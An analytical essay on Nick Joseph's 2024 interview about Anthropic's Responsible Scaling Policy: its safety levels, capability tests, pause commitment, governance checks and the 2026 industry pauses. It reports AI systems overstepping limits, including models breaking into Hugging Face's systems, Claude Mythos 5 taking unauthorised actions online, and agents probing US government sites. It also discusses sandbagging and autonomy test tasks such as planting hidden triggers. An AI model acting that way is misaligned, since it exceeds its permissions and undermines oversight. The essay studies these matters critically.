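# Nick Joseph on whether AI labs can be trusted to regulate themselves under scaling policies

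## The 2024 interview and the policy it was about

Nick Joseph leads pretraining at Anthropic, the American AI company that makes the Claude models. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict text. In 2024 Joseph gave an interview of nearly two and a half hours to 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice and runs a podcast. More than half of the interview was about Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP).

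A scaling policy is a company's published set of rules tying the safeguards it must have in place to the dangerous abilities its AI models show. It is a form of self-regulation, because the company writes, applies and enforces the rules itself, and no outside body can compel it to follow them. Rob Wiblin, the host, pressed Joseph on whether the public should trust a lab to regulate itself this way. Joseph defended the RSP but granted that it relies heavily on good faith inside the company. He also thought that strict requirements would ultimately need regulation behind them.

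Wiblin and Joseph spoke on 30 May 2024, and Wiblin and Harris (2024) released the interview on 22 August under the title *Nick Joseph on whether Anthropic's AI safety policy is up to the task*. Scaling policies were new at the time. OpenAI had published its version the previous December, and Google DeepMind's was about a week old. Wiblin had not heard of Google DeepMind's policy, and Joseph corrected him. Anthropic (2023) put version 1.0 of its own policy into effect on 19 September 2023, though Wiblin dated it to October. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists no further version until 15 October 2024, so version 1.0 was in force when the interview was recorded and when it was released.

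### Joseph's career

Joseph came to AI from the study of global poverty. He planned a doctorate in economics and in 2016 took a summer internship at GiveWell, a nonprofit that looks for charities that do the most good per dollar. Some people there told him to worry about superintelligent AI instead. He left thinking they were crazy, kept arguing with them for a few years, and felt he lost every debate. According to The Org's career profile, *Nicholas Joseph*, he trained neural networks for computer vision from December 2017 to May 2020 at Vicarious, an AI lab that had turned towards robotics.

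OpenAI turned Joseph down twice for safety work before hiring him on the third attempt. He spent about eight months on its safety team studying models that write code, which he found "pretty scary" because a model that can program is a first step towards one that can improve itself. Then the team's leaders left, most of them to start Anthropic, and he followed. The Org dates his move to January 2021. Anthropic had no code yet, and Joseph found he was most useful making training run faster. He later took over the pretraining team, which grew from five members to more than 40 by the time of the interview.

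In his introduction, Wiblin called Joseph one of Anthropic's original cofounders. A few minutes later, he described Joseph more loosely as one of a small group who left OpenAI alongside Dario and Daniela Amodei. Joseph's account fits the looser description. He said that others left to start the company and that he "also went to join" it, and he spoke of the founders in the third person. "Very early employee" seems the accurate term for him.

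Joseph told Wiblin on air that 80,000 Hours had coached him briefly at a conference and later urged him to move into safety work sooner than he had intended. Wiblin still asked tough questions. He had invited people on Twitter to share their biggest reservations about the RSP, and he put the most common of them to Joseph.

### How the RSP worked in May 2024

Joseph began by saying that designing the RSP was not his direct role and that many colleagues knew its details better than he did. He spoke as someone who has to work under the policy, since his team trains the models it is meant to constrain. His summary mostly matches the text, though the text is stricter on one point.

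The policy covered only catastrophic risks, meaning harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that came directly from an AI model and would not have happened without it. Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), based loosely on the biosafety levels that American laboratories follow for handling dangerous pathogens. Each level matched a degree of danger with two sets of precautions, one for training and storing a model and one for letting people use it. The first set was included because a thief could deploy a stolen model without any of the company's restrictions.

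| Level | Danger | Precautions for training and storage | Precautions for use |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Obviously none, as with a chess program | None | None |
| ASL-2 | Early signs of dangerous abilities, too unreliable to matter in practice | Security against opportunistic attackers; tests for signs of ASL-3 | Published model descriptions, usage rules, training to refuse harmful requests |
| ASL-3 | A substantial increase in the risk of catastrophic misuse, or low-level autonomy | Security that would probably stop non-state attackers and make theft expensive for states | Attack by expert testers that turns up no route to catastrophe; automated detection of misuse |
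| ASL-4 | Left undefined in 2023 | Left undefined | Left undefined |

Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before it first trained an ASL-3 model. Joseph defended the delay in defining it by saying that such definitions had a poor record. For example, people once expected that a machine able to master chess would be as smart as a human. He thought a dangerous ability becomes easier to define as one gets closer to it.

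Joseph used two coloured lines to explain how a model moves up a level. A red-line capability is one so dangerous that Anthropic should not train a model that has it until the next precautions are in place. His example from biology was a model that lets a non-expert make a weapon of mass killing as easily as an expert could. By the time a test found a red-line capability, the dangerous model would already exist. Anthropic therefore used yellow-line evaluations, which are easier tests meant to come up positive well before that point. The policy's term for them is "warning signs".

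Claude 3, released earlier in 2024, was the first model to go through the whole process, and Anthropic had to write many of the tests as well as run them. The biological weapons tests included multiple-choice questions, chosen so that a model that hadn't improved much on them probably couldn't help an attacker much. They also included trials in which some people worked through relevant tasks with Claude and others with a search engine, to see whether Claude made a significant difference. The autonomy tasks included slipping an exploit into a popular open-source program, planting a hidden trigger in another language model, stealing a login key from a mock-up of Anthropic's own service, and writing a worm that spreads to undefended machines.

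The policy set the threshold for the autonomy tasks at an overall success rate of 50%. Joseph considered this conservative because a model would have to chain many such steps together, and succeed at nearly all of them, to spread in the face of resistance. He added that a model with a 10% success rate is often easy to train up to 70%, which by itself would be a reason to set a lower threshold. The policy instead addressed this by counting any ability that further training could bring out for less than 1% of the original training cost.

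All of this depends on elicitation, the effort to draw out the most a model can do in a test. Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. So Anthropic tested a version of Claude 3 that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests, and Joseph thought it important that the company's best researchers help with elicitation.

Joseph did not run the tests himself, but he had to plan around them because they took place partway through training and the rest of the schedule depended on the results. The policy called for testing every three months and also after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that counts gains from better methods as extra computing power. Anthropic aimed for a sixfold buffer between the yellow line and the red line. In the worst case, a model falls just short of the yellow line at one test and is four times past it at the next, which leaves a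 factor of 1.5 before the red line.

That margin was a target, and Joseph said nobody knew the true distance between the two lines. Wiblin cited the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who thought the buffer was too thin because a sudden jump in ability, or poor elicitation at one of the checks, could carry a model past the red line unnoticed. Joseph replied that the buffer was smaller than the step from Claude 2 to Claude 3, a single generation of models. This felt reasonable to him, though he called it a judgement on which people could differ. With a buffer that small, the scheme could work only if Anthropic tested models during training, since a check on each finished model might come too late.

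Anthropic's evaluation placed Claude 3 at ASL-2. Joseph had expected this because he thought the model was slightly better than OpenAI's GPT-4, which had long been on the market without causing a catastrophe. Part of him found the exercise "kind of silly", but he valued it as practice at a time when mistakes would do little harm. The evaluation is decent evidence that Anthropic could carry out its procedure on a live training schedule. It is much weaker evidence of what the company would do with an unwelcome result, because nobody there seriously expected one.

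### What a failed test would have set off

Joseph described three possible outcomes when a model crosses a yellow line:

- The test was a bad one and the model clearly cannot do the dangerous thing. The company goes to the board and writes a better test.
- The danger may be real and the precautions are ready. The company switches them on and carries on.
- The danger is real and nobody knows how to secure the model. Training stops, or if the trouble lies only in releasing the model safely, the release waits.

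Joseph said the buffer gives Anthropic some time to work out which of these applies, ideally without a halt. Version 1.0 was less flexible. If the next level's security measures were already in place, training could continue once they were active. Otherwise, Anthropic had to pause training before finding out whether the test had been too sensitive. If it had been, training could resume only after the company formally amended the policy to include new tests. If the model really was close to the next level, training could resume only after Anthropic had defined that level and put its security measures in place. If a model had already passed the red line, Anthropic had to immediately lock access to its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and convene senior staff, including the chief executive, to decide whether to delete them.

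These rules put into practice the pause commitment, the promise the RSP became best known for. Anthropic promised to stop scaling up its models, hold back new releases, or both, whenever it could build more powerful models sooner than it could put the required safeguards in place. "Scaling" here included better algorithms as well as more computing power. The promise set no limit on how long a pause might last, and Anthropic said it would manage its finances so that it could afford one. Customers would keep the models they already had. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, Anthropic described the commitment as perhaps the "most notable aspect" of the RSP. The company dropped the commitment in February 2026.

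Joseph corrected Wiblin's impression that the Long-Term Benefit Trust decided what the RSP should contain. Anthropic's board of directors had the power to amend the policy, and version 1.0 required only that the board consult the Trust first. The Trust, which has no financial stake in Anthropic, elects some of the board's members and was designed to eventually elect most of them, so it influenced the policy mostly through the directors it chose. A designated employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, had to report to the board and the Trust every quarter on how well the company was following the policy. Anthropic also had to publish any change before acting on it, which let outsiders see the change but gave them no vote on it.

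### Joseph's public statements since

Joseph's main public appearance since then was an hour-long conversation with the startup investor Y Combinator, *Anthropic Head of Pretraining on Scaling Laws, Compute, and the Future of AI*, published on 30 September 2025. He talked mostly about pretraining: why predicting the next word beat other methods, how a small company built the software to train across many machines, and why adding computing power keeps producing better models. In 2024 he had named people and time as Anthropic's main bottlenecks and thought it had plenty of computing power, but a year later he stressed how badly a shortage of chips held back AI research.

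He also described the business as a loop in which better models make better products, the products bring in revenue, and the revenue buys computing power for the next round of training. This matters for the pause commitment because a lab that stops training interrupts the loop at its first step while its competitors continue. Joseph does not appear to have commented publicly on Anthropic's 2026 changes to the RSP.

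## Joseph's case for company policies now and binding rules later

Joseph weighed scaling policies against other options proposed in 2024. The simplest was no rules, which he thought irresponsible because the public would suffer much of the harm from a disaster. Another was for every company to pause. He told 80,000 Hours that he saw the sense in this, but that only the most safety-minded companies would stop, because AI products were already useful and the catastrophic risks were not yet obvious. Wiblin also raised strict liability, under which AI companies would pay for any significant harm their models did. Joseph said he was not a lawyer and skipped the question.

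### Agreement and incentives

Joseph's main argument was that a scaling policy separates whether a model is dangerous from what to do about it. People who disagree about the danger can still agree that if tests show a model can do a certain thing, the company must have certain precautions in place. Someone who thinks AI will never help anyone build a weapon can accept this rule because they expect the precautions never to be needed, while someone who expects that ability next year gets the precautions when it arrives. The rule also limits the harm from a bad forecast. If Joseph expected dangerous models in two years and they took ten, Anthropic would not have spent the extra eight working under expensive restrictions.

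Wiblin asked whether any sceptics had changed their minds. Joseph admitted that some still saw no point in thinking about the subject, but noted that OpenAI and Google had published similar policies. Large labs were therefore willing to adopt such policies, though at Anthropic, at least, no model had yet triggered the expensive safeguards.

The argument also needs tests that give a clear answer. Holden Karnofsky helped devise scaling policies in 2023 with METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and later led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy. In a personal essay, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he wrote that a model had come near the threshold by May 2025, when Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 protections because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, Anthropic still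 had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A sceptic and a worrier who had agreed on the rule could then still disagree about whether the model had met its condition.

The other half of Joseph's case was that the RSP gave Anthropic a financial reason to finish its safety work. The company could not sell an ASL-3 model until it could deploy it safely, so an unfinished safeguard would delay revenue just as an unfinished product would. Joseph said this put safety teams "under the same pressure as our product teams". He also liked that the policy's test was whether the company had succeeded, rather than how much it had spent or how hard it had tried.

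As evidence, he said that about once a week someone on a safety team asked him when ASL-3 would arrive, because their deadline was a level of model ability instead of a date, and that 8% of Anthropic's staff worked on security. The weekly question is the better evidence, since it suggests that staff treated the threshold as a real deadline. The 8% figure measures effort, which Joseph had just said was the wrong thing to look at, and it covered protecting staff computers and trade secrets as well as model weights. Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), published ten days before the interview, gave the same figure for "security-adjacent areas" and predicted that it would rise as models became more valuable to attackers. A company with secrets that valuable would hire security staff even without a scaling policy, though Anthropic credited the RSP with helping them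 decide what to work on first.

Karnofsky's later account supports Joseph on incentives but raises a problem that Joseph did not mention. Karnofsky believed the RSP had made Anthropic's models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. It gave a common goal to the researchers who built filters, the engineers who ran them in live products, and the staff who dealt with customers whose harmless requests the filters blocked. But he saw no way to meet the next levels' security requirements in time without something like a pause of several years. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" inside the company to declare that its models lacked the relevant abilities, although he did not think the company had made any unreasonable calls. Joseph's argument is therefore most convincing when a company can build the safeguard in time, because a company that ties its revenue to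 safety can also protect that revenue by concluding that the model doesn't need the safeguard.

### Vague terms, good faith and the need for regulation

Wiblin worried that the RSP's wording could let a company under pressure reach the answer it wanted. ASL-3 security had to make theft of the model weights "unlikely" for non-state attackers and costly for states, and a model counted as ASL-3 if access to it would "substantially increase" the risk of catastrophic misuse. He asked who was to say what "unlikely" and "substantially increase" meant.

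Anthropic had defined some of the surrounding terms in version 1.0. It measured the increase in risk against what people could already do with search engines and textbooks. It excluded about ten groups with the resources or backing of a state from the term "non-state attackers." It expected expert testers to spend at least many dozens of hours on each kind of misuse. But it gave no figure for how unlikely a theft had to be or how large an increase was substantial.

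Wiblin asked how useful an RSP would be if the people using it were neither very skilled nor committed to safety. Joseph first answered that his colleagues were both, which doesn't address other companies or Anthropic under different staff. But he called the criticism valid and said the policy "does rely a lot on people having a good-faith interpretation". He then added that "ultimately, I think you do need regulation to have these very strict requirements".

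Joseph hoped to make the RSP more concrete over time, but he worried that a precise specification that proved wrong could do serious harm, and that having to change it would reduce credibility. This worry probably applies even more to law, since legislatures tend to correct mistakes more slowly than company boards do, but Joseph did not make that argument. The reason he gave for not regulating immediately was that nobody yet knew what the tests or regulations should be.

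Wiblin suggested using numbers, as safety engineers do when they estimate the chance that an aircraft will fail. *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023) similarly proposed rebuilding the policies on established risk management. In *Responsible Scaling* (2024), the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, compared Anthropic's thresholds with government guidance and judged them probably too high. It also objected that some were relative. For example, Anthropic's tentative ASL-4 threshold for misuse compared the risk from AI with the risk that already existed without it, which does not show how large either risk is.

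Joseph replied that most people who hear "7%" assume someone calculated it. Here the figure would rest only on the judgement of security experts, because there was no data on how often governments that try to steal the weights succeed. Wiblin granted that an operator acting in bad faith could claim a number below the limit, but he still wanted numbers so that governments could see how much risk Anthropic was running. They might not realise this if the company privately put the yearly chance of theft at 1% to 3% and publicly called it extremely unlikely. Joseph did not really answer this. He said that staff should use such estimates among themselves, where he found them "extremely useful", but that would leave Anthropic's employees better informed about the danger than the people exposed to it.

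Joseph proposed that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others each try their own version of a scaling policy and report how it went. Policymakers would then use the lessons to write regulations. He said repeatedly that the policies were no substitute for regulation, partly because only law could bind companies that had no policy.

This is a sensible way to develop tests that nobody has run before, but it has two weaknesses. Lawmakers would be learning from what companies chose to publish about themselves, and version 1.0 committed the company to sharing test results only "where possible". Joseph also did not indicate when lawmakers would have learned enough from the trial, so a company that disliked regulation could keep saying the science was not ready. Karnofsky later observed that it is much easier for regulation to require what AI developers already do than what none of them do. If he is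 right, Joseph's trial can lead to laws, but they would mostly require safeguards that companies are willing to adopt voluntarily.

### The checks Joseph relied on in the meantime

Joseph gave 80,000 Hours several reasons why Anthropic would find it hard to break the RSP. The board had formally adopted it, so anyone who wanted to get round it would have to win over the directors, the company's leaders and then the staff. He said he would refuse an order to train a model and ignore the RSP, and that his own team would refuse the same order from him. An internal team checked that colleagues had run the tests properly. Employees could report breaches, and public criticism could add pressure.

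Joseph's promise to refuse carries some weight because his team trains the models. Together, these checks would make it difficult for Anthropic to quietly ignore its policy, but they would do much less to stop it from changing the policy. The most common reservation among the people Wiblin had consulted on Twitter was that nothing legally prevented Anthropic from dropping the RSP when it really mattered. Joseph answered that an employee who wanted to carry on after a failed test would hear "no" at every step up the chain. But once the board has approved an amendment, staff who follow the RSP are following the new version. Joseph defended the power to amend as a way of replacing bad tests, and Anthropic does need it for that, but the company also used it in February 2026 to remove the pause commitment.

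Reports of a breach stayed inside the company too. Anthropic had recently started letting employees report concerns anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) reviewed the reporting rules after Anthropic published them and found that they covered only breaches of the RSP, and that complaints about the officer went to the company's president. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on *Anthropic Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* asked where employees should go if they were worried enough to want to tell a government.

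Five days after Joseph's interview, a group of AI company employees wrote in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that concerned them were not yet regulated. The signatories were current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to LawAI, the Institute for Law & AI. The letter followed a scandal over exit paperwork that would have effectively barred OpenAI's former employees from ever criticising the company. Joseph was counting on whistleblowers to help until regulation arrived. But breaking a voluntary policy is not normally illegal in itself, so without some regulation, an employee who publicly revealed a breach of the RSP might have had little protection.

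He also thought people should judge companies by their track records, and cited Anthropic's long list of safety papers. Those papers are good evidence that the company cares about safety, but weaker evidence that it would give up revenue for it, since publishing research rarely requires that. One of Wiblin's respondents alleged that Anthropic had already broken less formal commitments not to advance the frontier of AI capabilities. Wiblin read this out but then asked how the company could rescind the RSP, and Joseph answered only that question. He did say that people should lose trust in Anthropic if it changed the RSP in a way that "everyone thought was silly and really added risks".

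### The OpenAI board

Wiblin called OpenAI "the elephant in the room". Its nonprofit board had the formal power to hold the company to its mission, and in November 2023 it fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned five days later after employees protested, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who had helped decide to fire him, lost their board seats when he returned, CBS News reported during the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. McCauley testified at the trial that the directors had real doubts about whether they could trust what Altman told them, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). She also described growing doubts that the board was meaningfully overseeing the for-profit business.

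The parallel with Anthropic is inexact, because the dispute was about Altman's honesty rather than a failed safety test. But the OpenAI board had trouble finding out what was happening at the company, and when it used its legal power to fire Altman, he was reinstated.

Joseph replied that Anthropic had put a lot of thought into the Long-Term Benefit Trust, that the Trust could elect directors, and that the directors had real authority. This doesn't answer the objection, because OpenAI's directors had authority too. He was more persuasive when he added that a company ultimately needs a culture in which everyone takes the risks seriously. That fits what happened at OpenAI, where employees helped decide the outcome, but they used their influence against the board. Joseph was relying on Anthropic's employees to use theirs in favour of the RSP, and outsiders have no control over whom the company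 hires or what those people come to want. Wiblin said he would rather put his faith in "something more powerful and more solid".

### Outside audit

Wiblin had in mind an outside body with different incentives. The law requires large corporations to bring in external auditors, so they cannot just write their own accounting standards and announce that they have followed them. He thought the same should apply when a test might stop a company from releasing a model, or even require it to delete one.

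Joseph said he "would also feel more comfortable" with that arrangement. He considered it impractical in 2024 because AI had no equivalent of accountancy, an established profession with clear rules. There was no auditor whom everyone trusted to take Anthropic's model and certify that it could not copy itself across the internet. Such an auditor would also need enough expertise to assess the model.

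He was right about the state of the field. METR and the British and American AI safety institutes were developing tests, but none had the standing of an accounting firm. Still, an outsider can be useful without being able to judge every danger. Someone with ordinary auditing skills could have checked whether Anthropic ran its tests on schedule and whether the board saw the results. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion proposed another modest step, in which a company would show an unpublished policy to an external auditor, who would then say publicly whether it was any good. Anthropic itself wanted outside experts to help validate its safeguards and had begun trying out partnerships. Without a mature auditing profession, Anthropic could not hand over the whole job in 2024, but that is a poor reason to keep all of it in-house.

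### Why good staff would matter even under strong laws

Joseph thought trustworthy employees would still be needed even with laws and auditors. He wanted "defence in depth", meaning several layers of protection, so that one catches what another misses. He thought regulation should be robust enough to restrain someone who ignores its spirit. If the rules don't cover a situation, a conscientious employee may still do the safe thing.

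His main example was elicitation, or drawing out a model's abilities during testing, and he named weak elicitation as his biggest reservation about Anthropic's RSP. A success shows that a model can perform a dangerous task, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it can't, because a better researcher or a little more training might have produced a success. Joseph quoted the saying "No negative result is final." Anthropic acknowledged that it could not guarantee it had drawn out every relevant ability. It also saw no clear distinction between trying extremely hard to elicit an ability and training the model to have it, which makes it hard to say when a tester has tried hard enough.

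Outsiders have an even harder time interpreting the results, because a harmless model tested thoroughly can get the same low score as a dangerous one tested carelessly. To tell the two apart, an outsider would need to repeat the test with more effort. Joseph pointed out that lab employees have an advantage here because they can train the model as well as prompt it. Much of the testing therefore falls to employees of the company whose product a bad result would delay.

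Anthropic had a partial remedy. Its Alignment Stress Testing team, which exists to challenge colleagues' safety work, assessed whether the tests of Claude 3 Opus, the largest Claude 3 model, might have failed to draw out the model's full capabilities. Anthropic gave the assessment to its board and included a summary in a report to the US Department of Commerce. The board and the department therefore got a second opinion, though it also came from Anthropic employees.

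Wiblin also raised the possibility of sandbagging, in which a capable model deliberately does badly on a test. Joseph hoped that weaker models would try this and fail, which would warn developers before stronger models could succeed, but he said this was not certain. Researchers could look for signs of deception in a private scratchpad where a model writes out its reasoning, or in the model's internal workings, but he wanted much more robust tools by the time models became dangerous.

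Joseph's other big reservation was about risks that Anthropic had missed or had expected to appear only in later models. He thought outsiders could help much more with this, since anyone can work out how a model might cause a catastrophe, write a test for it and publish it. He encouraged listeners to do so, and said that companies were very busy but could easily run a ready-made test.

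## Whether a promise to pause survives commercial pressure

Better tests would not help if Anthropic ignored a bad result, and Wiblin described a case in which acting on one would be very expensive. The RSP suggested that models at ASL-4 and above would need protection even from state-backed hackers, which nobody yet knew how to provide. Wiblin asked Joseph to suppose that such a model arrived before computer security had improved enough. Anthropic would have to keep it on a disconnected disk and could not train a better one. It would complain to the government, which might do nothing, while less careful companies carried on. After months or years of this, Wiblin said, Anthropic would have to take the risk or "just be rendered irrelevant". He expected strong pressure to weaken the RSP, and thought staff could give in to it, even if reluctantly.

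Joseph told 80,000 Hours that Anthropic should pause and put all its effort into safety and security, perhaps with help from outside experts. If that failed, it should publicly tell governments and other companies that the danger was imminent and that they needed to act too. He did not expect the RSP to demand zero risk. He thought Anthropic could usually trade some productivity for security, for example by letting only one person use the model, though he granted that even this might not be enough. He called falling behind "just a risk" and said the RSP added one more way for a company to fail, alongside building worse models.

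He also said that "people don't need to follow incentives" and pointed out that Wiblin could probably earn more by doing something other than podcasting. This is true of individuals but a weak analogy for a company that needs revenue to pay for staff and computing power, even one that had promised to budget for a pause.

More importantly, Joseph claimed that clear evidence of danger would change how everyone else behaved. He thought people opposed a pause in 2024 because they did not believe in the risk, rather than because they did not care about it. Once the risk was "very clear, very immediate and tangible", he argued, no company would want to cause a disaster and no government would want to have allowed one. Wiblin was partly persuaded, and mentioned commentator Stefan Schubert's term "sleepwalk bias", the assumption that people in the future will do nothing about obvious problems.

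### Stopping alone

Joseph's answer is in tension with his case against a general pause. He objected that such a pause would have an "adverse selection effect", in which only the most safety-minded companies would stop. The result could be the same if Anthropic stopped because its own safeguards had failed, since the most careful company would be paused while the others continued.

Joseph tried to resolve this through timing. If a company paused, he would want it to publish tests showing that its models had catastrophic abilities, describe its failed attempts to make them safe, and recommend that everyone else pause until the problem was solved. This would probably persuade more people than a pause in 2024 would have. But persuasion takes time, and until it works, only the careful company has stopped. If it never works, the adverse selection Joseph feared happens anyway, with more dangerous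 models.

The RSP allowed Anthropic to loosen its requirements because of what others were doing. Wiblin understood this to apply if Anthropic was being "sufficiently outpaced" by a competitor with no serious scaling policy, and suggested that it could defeat the policy's purpose. Joseph said the provision was "a last resort" and not a "get-out-of-jail-free card" for a company falling behind commercially. He had in mind a final race to build human-level AI, in which the stakes might be high enough to justify proceeding anyway.

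The clause in version 1.0 was narrower than either of them suggested. Anthropic wrote that in an extreme emergency, "we could envisage a substantial loosening of these restrictions as an emergency response". Its example was a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI would help defend against it. Anthropic would loosen the restrictions only after consulting governments, and would make its case publicly as far as possible. An ordinary commercial rival would not have qualified, so the clause fits Joseph's phrase "last resort" better than his own example does.

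Anthropic widened the clause in version 2.0, less than five months after the interview. The clause could now apply if any frontier developer passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards, reasoning that it would add little to the total risk. It would also have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to regulate. This was much closer to the clause Wiblin had described.

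### The end of the pause commitment

On 24 February 2026, before Wiblin's scenario had arisen, Anthropic published version 3.0 of the RSP, which removed the promise to stop regardless of what other companies did. The new version separates the measures Anthropic plans to take on its own from a more ambitious set that it recommends for the whole industry. It also requires a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals that Anthropic described as "nonbinding but publicly-declared". Every three to six months, the company must publish a Risk Report that assesses the overall danger from its models and discloses where its safeguards fall short of its recommendations for the industry. Some of these reports need outside review.

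A limited promise to delay remains in an appendix on competitors. It applies if Anthropic has a significant lead over other developers and cannot make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk from a highly capable model. Anthropic would then delay development or deployment as needed, but only until it no longer believed it had that lead. This largely avoids the adverse selection problem, because Anthropic would no longer be promising to pause while others overtook it. It also means the promise would expire in the situation Wiblin described, where rivals are catching up and the model still isn't safe.

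Anthropic gave three reasons for the change:

- It had found the thresholds much more ambiguous than expected, and its uncertainty about whether a model had crossed one made for a weak public case that others should act.
- The political climate had turned against regulation, and safety had made little headway with the federal government.
- Some of the precautions for later levels might be impossible for one company to achieve. It cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, which judged the highest standard of security for model weights "currently not possible" and likely to require help from the national security community.

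Anthropic could have kept the commitment and defined the later safeguards so loosely that it could easily comply. It rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, put the competitive argument more bluntly, telling *Time* magazine he thought it would help nobody if Anthropic stopped training models, and that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. Karnofsky was more specifically concerned that security requirements Anthropic could not meet in time were putting pressure on its judgements about its own models.

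These reasons are hard to reconcile with Joseph's forecast that evidence of danger would be clear and would prompt governments to act. In February 2026 Anthropic found that its evidence was unclear and that governments had acted slowly, though it credited the RSP with informing early transparency laws. Its reasons resembled those Wiblin gave in 2024 for thinking that Anthropic could not solve the problem alone.

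Chris Painter, METR's director of policy, read a draft of the new version and found the change understandable. He still took it as a bad sign, because it suggested that methods for measuring and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models. He also worried that without fixed thresholds, the danger could rise gradually, with no single moment when anyone raised the alarm. Harsher critics objected that gathering and publishing information would not stop Anthropic from training and releasing more powerful models.

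Joseph had found it hard to imagine someone at Anthropic saying "There's a bunch of money on the table" and asking to skip the RSP for one model. He was right that Anthropic would not skip it. The company used its own procedure to amend the policy, and it announced and explained the change. But the amendment removed the commitment as completely as a breach would have. The sceptics Wiblin had consulted therefore predicted more accurately what would happen to the promise, although the wider forecast that Anthropic would never pause in practice was still untested in February.

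By Joseph's own test, trust in Anthropic should fall if everyone thought the change was silly and it really added risk. The change literally passes, since Painter and others did not think it was silly, but the test is very easy to pass because one reasonable defender is enough. It is more useful to ask whether the change added risk. People disagree about that because they compare the change with different alternatives. If the alternative was for Anthropic to stop while other companies built equally dangerous models, dropping the promise may have added little risk and kept a relatively careful company at the frontier. If a pause by Anthropic would have convinced governments or rivals to act, dropping the promise gave up a valuable warning.

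Joseph's argument partly supports the second view, because he thought a pause backed by evidence would be much more convincing than a general call for one. Risk Reports can still supply the evidence, but a company that publishes a worrying report and keeps training warns less convincingly than one that stops. The amendment is therefore a reason to put less trust in Anthropic's promises about its future conduct, even for someone who thinks it made the right decision.

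### Pauses after the incidents of summer 2026

Both OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training later that year. The immediate causes were mostly incidents rather than the slow approach to a threshold that Joseph and Wiblin had discussed. During an internal test, several OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). In this stage of training, which comes after pretraining, a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when it announced the pause on 18 August.

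OpenAI's second reason was closer to what a scaling policy is meant to do. Preliminary evidence suggested that its forthcoming Astra model might meet the "Critical" threshold for cyberattack abilities in OpenAI's framework. The company kept many Astra workloads paused until they met stricter security requirements, and estimated that the new monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing used for the inference it covered. OpenAI said the work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

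Anthropic also had incidents, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. Axios (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, reported that the company had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments on unreleased models for several weeks. It had also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and reassigned teams had to meet set security criteria before returning to their old jobs. Most of the training had resumed by 1 September. Axios wrote that both companies had slowed some work but "neither is stopping".

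In September OpenAI again paused training of its latest models, after its agents acted beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that this time OpenAI set no end date and said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". OpenAI also expected to pause again as AI developed.

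These episodes weaken the claim that only the most careful company would ever stop, because Anthropic's closest rival also stopped, at some cost, and announced it first. The episodes also partly support Joseph's view that companies behave differently once a danger is tangible. The effect on the American government was much less clear. President Trump agreed with President Xi to share information about AI dangers, but then told reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes".

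Short pauses after an incident also help a company commercially, since it could lose customers if it lost control of its models. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, observed that the two companies seemed to be competing to look attentive to safety without slowing so much that customers left for a better model. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee and co-founder of an AI standards nonprofit, called the pauses a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

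### The pretraining delay of November 2026

Anthropic's next delay affected pretraining, the stage Joseph runs. In an essay on 30 November, chief executive Dario Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said Anthropic wanted a higher standard of alignment (making a model behave as intended) and better security for its weights, and that no incident or credible concern about one had prompted the decision. StanislavKrym (2026) reposted the announcement on LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*.

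Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from its reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams. It was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). If it was not satisfied with its progress by January, it could extend the delay.

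This looks a lot like a small version of what Joseph had said Anthropic should do in Wiblin's scenario. The company held back a training run, moved people to safety and security work, and used the announcement to ask for legislation. The timing was commercially sensitive. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, noted that Anthropic's shares had begun trading on 19 November, after the largest initial public offering on record raised $81 billion.

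Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Nolan reported that the shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Investors may have thought the delay would cost little, valued Anthropic's reputation for safety, or bought for some unrelated reason, and one morning's trading is too little evidence to tell which. Anthropic also had reasons besides revenue to show restraint, since more than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters on the day of its market debut and several prominent safety researchers had recently broken with the company.

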